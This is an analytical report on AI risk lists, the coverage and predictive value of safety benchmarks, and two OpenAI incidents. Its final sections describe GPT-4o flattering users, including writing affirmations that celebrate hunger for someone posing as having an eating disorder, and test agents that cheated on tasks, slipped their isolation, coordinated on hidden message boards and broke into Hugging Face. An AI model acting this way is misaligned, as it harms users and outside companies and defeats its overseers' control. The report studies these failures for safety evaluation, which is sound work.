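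The researchers sorted the entries into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious use; human-computer interaction (such as relying too much on a chatbot); social, economic and environmental harm; and failures of AI systems themselves. They divided these into 24 subdomains. There are far fewer than 1,725 different risks, because many documents name the same ones and some entries are parts of others. The documents covered an average of eight subdomains each, and none covered more than 20. Only 7% mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting.

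The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) instead lists mostly causes of harm. Besides the four risks that every signatory must assess, it names 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias. Some, such as the ability to use tools, are harmless in themselves but could contribute to several kinds of harm.

### Why the share covered depends on the list

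By a rough count, OpenAI's three tracked categories (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement) fall under three of the EU's four main risks (75%), three of its 14 capabilities (21%) and two of MIT's 24 subdomains (8%). The share of the range that the same tests address at least in part therefore depends on the list used.

None of these percentages is the correct one, because risk has no natural unit. MIT's researchers put cyberattacks and all weapons in one subdomain but divided social, economic and environmental harm into six. Counting subdomains also gives plagiarism the same weight as a pandemic, and the repository has no information on how likely or severe each risk is.

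The repository is also incomplete. It can't include risks that nobody has published, and Slattery and colleagues left out documents that weren't in English or that covered only one sector or kind of risk. The nine documents they added in December 2025 required no new subdomain, which is somewhat reassuring. It would be stronger evidence that the repository covers most kinds of risk if people who write lists of AI risks didn't read one another's lists.

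### What six widely used benchmarks ask

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how many benchmark questions relate to the capabilities and propensities in the EU code. They chose five benchmarks that seemed relevant from those used in five large developers' public documents, leaving out tests of coding and mathematics, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

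That is too many for people to read, so the researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with every capability and propensity it tested. They first had experts label 597 of the questions and compared the results. Their measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is built like surrogacy value, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

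If two people would agree on 60% of labels by chance and actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The model's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

The model labelled most questions as tests of hallucination (making up false information) or of unreliable performance.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Labelled hallucination | Labelled reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
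| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 77% | 24% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 7% | 1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83% | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 | 36% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult questions written by experts | 2,500 | 74% | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 790 | 93% | 7% |
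| Average of the six | | | 61.6% | 31.2% |

Averaging the six percentages stops MMLU, which has 59% of the questions, from dominating the result. The columns overlap because one question can have several labels. Prandi and colleagues describe 61.6% and 31.2% as shares of the questions relevant to the code, but their counts produce these figures only when divided by the total number of questions.

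No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. None tested whether it would collude with other AI systems.

Prandi and colleagues then estimated coverage of the EU's four main risks. The code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to each risk, so they decided this themselves. The table compares their estimates with the number of questions on the capabilities most central to each risk.

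| Risk | Questions on any related capability or propensity | Questions on the central capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% of all questions | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| CBRN weapons | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN) |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber) |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 (evading oversight, self-replication, AI research) |

Manipulation appears well covered only because Prandi and colleagues counted hallucination and bias as parts of it. The 642 questions on manipulation itself are 0.3% of the total. Even the 0.4% figure for loss of control overstates its coverage, since nearly all of those questions concern misalignment, and most of the misalignment questions ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams.

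### How far to trust these counts

Many of the labels are imprecise. The model labelled 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, largely because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. But someone who gets a history date wrong may not know it, which is different from inventing a source.

At least one label looks like an error. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, the same number it labelled as tests of hallucination. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the exam gives this tendency high priority, but it is hard to see how three-quarters of an academic exam could test it.

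The comparison with experts also provides little evidence about rare categories. If the corpus contains only 17 questions on CBRN weapons, a sample of 597 had about a 5% chance of including even one, so it can't show whether the model recognizes such questions. The zeros are still believable, because a general-knowledge exam is unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

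The study's main limit is that its six benchmarks are mostly general ones and don't include the dangerous-capability evaluations that developers run before a release. Prandi and colleagues found in their own survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, but they didn't include these tests among the six. They acknowledge that companies use more specialized evaluations, but reply that many of these are confidential and none is part of a standard public system for holding developers to account.

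That is a reasonable complaint about public standards. Given the zeros, a developer can't use good scores on these six benchmarks as evidence about loss of control. But the zeros don't rule out other tests for these risks, since developers publish some specialized results, such as Anthropic's virology scores.

The final code also divides risks differently from the list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that Prandi and colleagues used, perhaps because the code has changed. It separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values, and adds capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights.

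### What 210 safety benchmarks look for

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks that researchers designed for safety, which makes their sample more relevant. They searched papers from machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "red teaming" together with "benchmark". They stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

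They classified each benchmark by two questions: whether people who test AI for safety are aware of the risk, and whether anyone understands it.

| Category | State of knowledge | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Testers are aware of the risk and understand it | 170 (81%) | A fixed set of prompts that tend to produce toxic text |
| Known unknowns | Testers expect the risk but don't fully understand it | 33 (16%) | A program that searches for new ways around a model's safeguards |
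| Unknown knowns | Researchers elsewhere understand the risk, but safety testers overlook it | 5 (2%) | Failure on data unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw the risk | 2 (1%) | Unexpected herd behaviour among several models |

Two researchers first classified ten benchmarks independently and discussed their differences. The team then divided up the full set, and a second person checked each classification. The researchers describe the exact counts as indicative, which seems right because the boundaries are debatable. For instance, a program that searches for new jailbreaks is looking for new examples of a known risk.

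The 81% figure describes how researchers test, which is mostly by checking for failures they already expect. It doesn't measure which risks have tests. The 170 benchmarks could include tests for every subdomain in MIT's repository and still all be classed as known knowns, as long as each used fixed questions about a documented risk.

Some of the imbalance is also unavoidable, because a researcher writing a benchmark usually has to decide what counts as failure, and by then the risk is no longer unforeseen. One of the two benchmarks in the last row used a language model to generate new tests and uncovered unexpected behaviour, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophancy benchmark written today would test a known risk. The low count for unknown unknowns is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than the low count for unknown knowns, where safety researchers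 could use knowledge that already exists.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) came with an explicit statement of which risks they covered. Without one, a developer can't easily tell which risks a good score leaves out.

### Coverage and prediction

Coverage is the share of listed risks that a suite tests. Prediction is how well the suite's results indicate a model's actual risks, including those the suite doesn't test. Ecologists found the same difference when they studied caribou. The caribou's range overlaps with those of most boreal mammals and birds, but its best habitat is a poor guide to the best land for birds.

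Suppose a developer is worried about ten risks and can choose between two test suites. The narrow suite tests two of the risks very accurately, and in earlier models its scores explained 80% of the variation in each of the other eight. The broad suite tests all ten, but each test explains only 10% of the variation in the risk it is named after. Although the narrow suite has 20% coverage and the broad one has 100%, the narrow suite reduces the typical error in estimating an untested risk by 55% (since √(1 − 0.8) is about 0.45), while the broad suite reduces the typical error for each risk by only 5%.

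The numbers above are invented, but a test can easily measure its own subject badly. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks used single exchanges, although people often talk to a chatbot at length. They also show that similar refusal rates can leave very different numbers of requests unrefused. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, refused 81% of requests for sexual content and 85% of requests involving violence or extremism. In a large collection of real conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% of requests, and violence or extremism made up 0.79%. Multiplying these shares by the model's non-refusal rates gives about 115 unrefused requests per 10,000 for sexual content and 12 for violence or extremism. The collection may not represent all users, but a tenfold difference would probably remain in a more representative sample.

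Tests for different risks can also overlap in what they measure. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks may mostly reflect a model's general capability. If so, a suite with a test for each of MIT's 24 subdomains might largely measure general capability 24 times. The scores would be closely correlated, and a developer could drop most of the tests without losing much information. But neither version of the suite would help much in assessing a risk that depends on something else, such as whether a capable model tends to deceive its users.

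To learn how well tests predict risks, researchers have to give the same models several tests and compare the scores. The count of 194,955 questions and the classification of 210 benchmarks describe the tests, not how models' results relate to one another.

The EU code already relies on benchmark scores to predict risk in one place. It allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on relevant "light-weight benchmarks". The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of no other reason to think the risk has grown. These extra conditions help, but the benchmark condition is useful only if a model that became more dangerous would also score higher. Including questions about the risk is neither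 necessary nor sufficient for a benchmark to meet that requirement.

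## Twelve models on four safety benchmarks, and whether one result predicts another

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email and web browsers. It reports that the four benchmarks ranked the models in unrelated orders. However, one set of scores may be reversed, and correcting it would remove much of the disagreement.

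Li and colleagues also sorted 40 agent benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, by the kinds of risk they mainly test.

| Risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | Agents collude to fix prices | 9 |
| Memory | An attacker plants false records in an agent's notes | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | An agent resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | An agent leaks medical data | 6 |
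| Prompt injection | An agent obeys instructions hidden in an email it reads | 5 |
| Tool mistakes | An agent deletes the wrong file | 5 |
| Direct misuse | An agent carries out a fraud for its user | 4 |
| Misalignment | An agent breaks a rule to meet a target | 4 |
| Environment | A household robot follows a dangerous instruction | 3 |
| Robustness | An agent acts safely or unsafely depending on how a request is worded | 0 |

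The total exceeds 40 because some benchmarks have two main subjects. Only 7% of the documents in MIT's repository mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting, but more benchmarks here cover that risk than any other. The count overstates how well some risks are covered. For example, the six memory benchmarks all test attacks, and none tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when it summarizes a long conversation to save space, which has already happened to real users.

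### Four tests of twelve models

The four benchmarks in the experiment cover three of these ten risks:

- **AgentHarm** has a user ask the agent to carry out harmful tasks. Li and colleagues used 50 of them.
- **AgentDojo** tests prompt injection. They used 250 attacks, 50 in each of five settings such as banking and travel booking.
- **InjecAgent** also tests prompt injection. They used 50 attacks, in a stronger version because most models scored almost zero on the basic one.
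- **ODCV-Bench** puts the agent under pressure to meet a performance target by breaking legal or ethical rules. It has 40 scenarios, each in two versions.

Higher scores in the table mean less safe behaviour, as Li and colleagues report them.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
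| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

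Two models ranked so differently from one benchmark to another that either result would have been a poor guide to the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the safest on AgentHarm but had the second-highest rate of misconduct on ODCV-Bench. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent but had the second-lowest rate of misconduct on ODCV-Bench.

To summarize the agreement among all four rankings, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. The calculation starts by adding up each model's ranks on all the tests. If the tests agree, some models have low totals and others have high ones. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. With *m* tests, *n* models, and *S* as the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average,

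W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

For example, if two tests rank three models identically, their rank totals are 2, 4 and 6, so *S* is 8 and *W* is 96/96, or 1. If the second test reverses the order, every total is 4 and *W* is 0.

Random rankings give a W above 0, because the totals differ a little by luck. W is tied to the average rank correlation between pairs of tests:

average correlation = (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1).

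Random rankings have an average correlation of 0, so their W averages 1/*m* for *m* tests, or 0.25 for four. Li and colleagues obtained 0.10, which corresponds to an average correlation of (4 × 0.10 − 1)/3, or −0.2. The lowest possible average is −0.33, because four rankings can't all be opposites. The p-value was 0.94, so about 94% of random sets of rankings would agree at least as well as these four did.

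### Problems with the scores

This calculation covers 11 models, because Llama 4 Maverick did not finish AgentHarm. Ten of the 11 scored zero on InjecAgent, so it gives almost no information about their order. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 scored between 4% and 20%, and with only 50 tasks, the confidence intervals of the best and worst of those ten overlap. Noise like this pushes W towards the value expected by chance, even if the underlying risks are related. With the standard correction for the many ties, the published scores give a W of 0.19 instead of 0.10. That is still below 0.25, so the conclusion doesn't change.

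The AgentDojo scores are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues attribute the three scores of 100% to a real weakness in highly capable agents, which they say follow every instruction, including an attacker's. But the same three models resisted every prompt injection on InjecAgent, and to score 100% on AgentDojo they would also have had to complete practically all of the attackers' tasks without a mistake.

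Other researchers have found much lower rates on AgentDojo. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, which appears to document the version that Li and colleagues ran, reports that attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% of the time against GPT-4o, both older models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested six newer models on AgentDojo and found that comparable attacks succeeded 0.0% to 2.2% of the time.

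A likely explanation is that someone reversed the scale. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" score. Inspect Evals defines this score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which means the opposite. The company Invariant Labs defines it as whether the attacker can achieve the goal. If the software records a 1 for each successful attack, subtracting the score from 1 gives the share of attacks that failed. In that case, the three models at 100% would have resisted practically every attack, and Grok 4.20, apparently the safest of the 12, would be the most vulnerable.

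This is only a suspected error, but correcting it would change the result a great deal. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56 (p of about 0.01). Much of that agreement comes from Grok, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests. The other ten models tie on InjecAgent, so without Grok only three tests can rank them, and W for those three is 0.48. With ten models, that is not significantly higher than 0.33, the average for random rankings on three tests.

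On this reading, the benchmarks give consistent results for one very unsafe model and only weakly consistent results for the rest. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ranked 13 models under various evaluation conditions. Models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved, one by as many as nine places. A developer could therefore use one benchmark to spot an unusually unsafe model but not to choose between two ordinary ones.

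The reversals for Gemini and Llama don't involve AgentDojo, so they hold whether or not the AgentDojo column is corrected. Correcting it also wouldn't make AgentDojo a good predictor of results on harder tests of the same risk. With the correction, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would both have near-perfect records on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, but in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 58% to 59% of cases and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 10% to 13%.

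### Different settings within one benchmark

Li and colleagues also compared the model rankings from AgentDojo's settings, using another rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of model pairs that two settings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between any two of the banking, travel, Slack (workplace chat) and office settings ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, which means they put about 88% to 96% of pairs in the same order. The fifth setting agreed less well with the others, but only five models completed it.

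AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench had the strongest correlation of any two different benchmarks (tau = −0.53), but it was not significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of pairs they compared. Reversing the AgentDojo scores changes the correlation to +0.53.

The agreement among settings shows that a model vulnerable to these attacks in a banking task is usually vulnerable to them in a travel task too. Li and colleagues also treat it as confirmation that the scores of 100% are genuine, but it can't confirm that, because four reversed rankings would agree with one another just as well. The settings share a type of attack and a scoring method, so predicting one from another is roughly like using one group of beetles to predict a closely related group.

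Models can also rank in opposite orders on two scenarios from the same benchmark. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had three models attack and defend against one another in 21 scenarios. Overall, attacks succeeded in 8% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6, 10% against GPT-5.4 and 17% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A larger follow-up on a few scenarios used Opus as the attacker. When the models had to protect a secret such as a password, Opus failed in 38 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. When they had to resist someone who falsely claimed authority, Opus never failed, GPT-5.4 failed once and Gemini failed 47 times.

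Both scenarios involve manipulating an agent, and most lists would put them under the same risk. A developer who tested only the second would have concluded that Opus was almost impossible to manipulate.

### Comparisons with more models

With only 11 or 12 models, chance can produce impressive patterns. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* with three agent benchmarks, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the agent behaved unsafely.

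With 18 models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge measures was +0.02. With seven models it was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognizing harmless behaviour. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They still found that the 18 models ranked differently on the three benchmarks.

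Some of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks are scored. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score of all 18 models on AgentHarm but was the second most vulnerable on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, since a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

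A larger sample suggests that safety has several dimensions, but fewer than there are benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying factors accounted for 77% of the variation. The first is roughly how strictly a model refuses. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The second factor, which two benchmarks measured, had a correlation of 0.01 with strictness, and the third had a correlation of 0.65 with it.

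So a developer that ran several tests of strictness could probably drop some and lose little information. It would learn almost nothing about the second factor from these tests, however many it kept.

### Knowledge, refusal and severity in one field

The studies above compare different kinds of risk, while *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only chemical and biological risk. It measures how much hazardous knowledge each of 12 commercial models has, how well the model maintains its refusals (its defence), and how severe its answers are when it complies.

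| Pair of measures | Rank correlation | Square of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defence | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Defence and severity | 0.33 | 0.11 |

These correlations are about equal to or somewhat higher than the average correlation of 0.35 between groups of species. But with 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. Jin and colleagues conclude that the three measures are not redundant, but do not call them independent.

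More knowledgeable models tended to have stronger defences, perhaps because both improve in newer models. But when those defences failed, the better-defended models gave answers that were no milder and, if anything, slightly more severe. A developer who measured only refusals would therefore learn little about how much damage a successful attacker could do.

Jin and colleagues also publish separate scores for biology and chemistry, which show how well one subject predicts the other. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two subjects is 0.70 for knowledge and 0.89 for defence. Scores on the same measure in two neighbouring subjects therefore agreed more closely than scores on two different measures within the same field. Some of the agreement between subjects must come from using the same procedure and graders for both.

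OpenAI uses biological tests as an indicator of chemical risk. For knowledge, the correlation between the two fields was fairly good, at 0.70, but there was one large exception. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked ninth of the 12 models in biological knowledge and second in chemical knowledge. A developer who tested only biology would underestimate that model's chemical knowledge, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

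The model's score may understate its knowledge of biology. Jin and colleagues measured the knowledge shown in a model's answers, so safeguards that block biology questions could have lowered the score. A developer can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards, as OpenAI does for biological weapons, but outside researchers usually can't.

### Evidence that capabilities rise together

Capability benchmarks agree with each other on how models rank much more than safety benchmarks do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that worked well enough. They grouped the benchmarks by subject, such as reasoning or knowledge for capability, and bias or refusal for safety.

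Capability benchmarks on the same subject consistently ranked the models in similar orders, as did most capability benchmarks on different subjects, except for summarization. A knowledge test often predicted a model's rank on a reasoning test as well as another reasoning test did. Correlations between safety benchmarks, however, were often close to zero or negative, even when the benchmarks covered the same subject, such as refusal or bias.

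Desai and colleagues also used individual questions to test whether assuming a separate ability for each benchmark predicted models' answers better than assuming a single shared ability. They measured prediction on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Assuming two abilities improved the score by only 0.011 for pairs of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but by 0.062 for pairs in which one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

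These results support the idea of a general capability factor, a single underlying ability that raises scores on many tests. Such a factor would help explain how a few capability tests could stand in for others, but it can also make a safety benchmark misleading. Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that many safety benchmarks rank models much as a general capability score does. Desai and colleagues found this for benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, which correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

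BBQ is the social-bias benchmark among the six that Prandi and colleagues included. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new commercial model, and a higher score may show only that the model reasons better.

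A test's format also affects which models look alike. Benchmarks that used an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to agree, whatever their subject. In the main statistical comparison, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. If a developer's virology and cyber tests use the same AI grader, some of the correlation between them may come from the grader.

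### Why the agreement is weaker among similar models

The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The smallest of these models will score below the largest on almost any two capability tests. A developer deciding whether to release a new model usually compares it with a few others of similar strength, and the correlation is likely to be lower among those models.

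Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across models of every size, and a developer looks only at models whose scores on the first test vary a third as much. If the relationship between the tests is otherwise unchanged, the correlation in this narrower group is

(0.9 × ⅓) / √(1 − 0.9² + 0.9² × ⅓²) = 0.57.

Scores on the first test accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on the second across all the models, but only 32% within the group. Groups of species likewise often match each other more closely across large regions than within small ones.

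The scores of Jin and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Their models date from March 2023 to August 2026, and the same three, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, score lowest in both biological and chemical knowledge. Without them, the correlation between the two subjects falls from 0.70 to 0.30. That lower figure is very uncertain, since only nine models remain and Claude Opus 4.8 strongly affects it. Still, much of the original correlation arose because older models know less in general.

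### Propensities and safeguards differ between developers

If a general factor also determined how models behave, capability scores would predict propensities. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing models' scores on two exam-style knowledge benchmarks with three other results: success at multi-step retail tasks, whether a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and whether it refused harmful requests when users tried to jailbreak it. They later added more models to the last two comparisons.

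| Result compared with general knowledge | Rank correlation, first sample | Rank correlation, larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Success at retail tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Refusing despite jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Models' knowledge predicted their success at ordinary tasks reasonably well, but its correlations with the two safety results were weaker and less stable. More knowledgeable models at first seemed more likely to blackmail or leak, but most of that pattern disappeared when the researchers added models. The correlation between knowledge and refusing despite jailbreaks grew from almost nothing to a modest 0.34. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

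The developer was a better predictor. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in models' ranks on blackmail and leaks, and for more than half on jailbreaks. The comparison covers only seven developers, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a company's training methods and safeguards plausibly affect propensities in ways that a knowledge exam can't measure. For this reason, some benchmarks test propensity separately. PropensityBench (2025), which Li and colleagues include among their 40, uses 5,874 scenarios to test what models would do if they had dangerous tools.

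Safeguard scores can correlate across tests, as capability scores do. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and refusing despite jailbreaks, and Jin and colleagues' scores for defence in biology and chemistry agreed even more closely. In both cases the two tests measure much the same behaviour, refusing a user's harmful request. A company that trains its model to refuse requests about poisons will probably train it to refuse requests about viruses too. That training doesn't necessarily teach the model to ignore instructions hidden in an email, or to obey the law when it has a sales target to meet.

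For a developer with a few headline tests, the general factor is most useful as a warning. If a new model does much better than its predecessors at virology and hacking, it has probably also improved at untested dangerous tasks. Low scores on those two tests are weaker evidence that the model is bad at the untested tasks, because models of similar strength can differ a good deal from one subject to another. Neither result helps much in predicting whether the model would blackmail someone, so the developer has to test for that directly.

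## Two AI incidents compared with the risk lists then in force

OpenAI has twice published a detailed account of harmful behaviour that its tests had not predicted. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Both accounts describe what OpenAI had measured beforehand, so readers can check whether those tests gave any warning.

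### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please people by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

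The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But OpenAI also tested the combined model, so it could have caught the problem then.

| Check before release | What it covered | Warning of sycophancy |
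|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of usefulness | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | None; results generally looked good |
| Safety tests that can block a release | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | None reported |
| Tests for severe risks | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, for models that may be at the frontier | Not designed to detect it |
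| Trial with a small number of users | Whether people liked the model | None; they liked it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |

OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran the severe-risk tests on this update, but they probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. The update mainly changed how the model responded to users, and presumably left its virology and hacking abilities about the same. If two versions of a model get the same score on a test, the test can't distinguish them, however well its scores predict differences among unrelated models.

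None of the three tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had published earlier that month covered sycophancy. OpenAI had just removed the closest category, persuasion. Even a persuasion test might have missed the problem, because such tests usually measure whether a model can change people's minds, and a sycophantic model agrees with what they already think.

OpenAI knew about the risk. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. None of this work had yet produced a test that OpenAI ran before releases.

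The trial with users was misleading, because people are likely to give better ratings to a model that flatters them. OpenAI had also just begun training the model on similar ratings, so the ratings had become a poorer guide to what they were supposed to represent, as the owl count did after managers put up nest boxes.

Only the expert testers gave any warning, and OpenAI released the update despite their doubts because users liked it. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision. The value of the warning is hard to judge, because testers may have similar doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless.

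After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It did not describe the new sycophancy tests or say what result would block a release.

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as flattery even when it could not measure them perfectly. Weeks earlier, it had said it would track a severe risk only if the risk could be measured. If an expert's judgement is enough to delay a model that flatters people, it should probably also be enough for OpenAI to start tracking a severe risk.

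One fair reason to leave sycophancy off a list of catastrophes is that people noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI reversed the update. But people noticed partly because the change was sudden, and milder sycophancy may go on for longer. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025, a month before the update.

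### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that led to the break-in, consists of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the limits of its models' abilities. It meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared service for installing software, and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face.

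METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the counts are approximate. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says it noted in the report any omission important to its conclusions.

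Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check their method. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is far below the level of harm that either of OpenAI's frameworks covers.

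The agents' methods fell under cybersecurity, a category that OpenAI tracked. But in the usual cyber scenario, a malicious person uses a model to attack someone, and here no person wanted the attack. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. That makes the incident a case of loss of control, which OpenAI's legal framework had listed since May 2026, though its tiers for that risk were mostly exploratory. Neither framework had a separate category for coordination among agents.

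This uncertainty about categories may have delayed OpenAI's response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to ExploitGym agents and advised that the test need not stop. After the agents' activity crashed the shared service in early July, OpenAI fixed the security flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response had not understood the significance of the messages. Its technical report says that such behaviours "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

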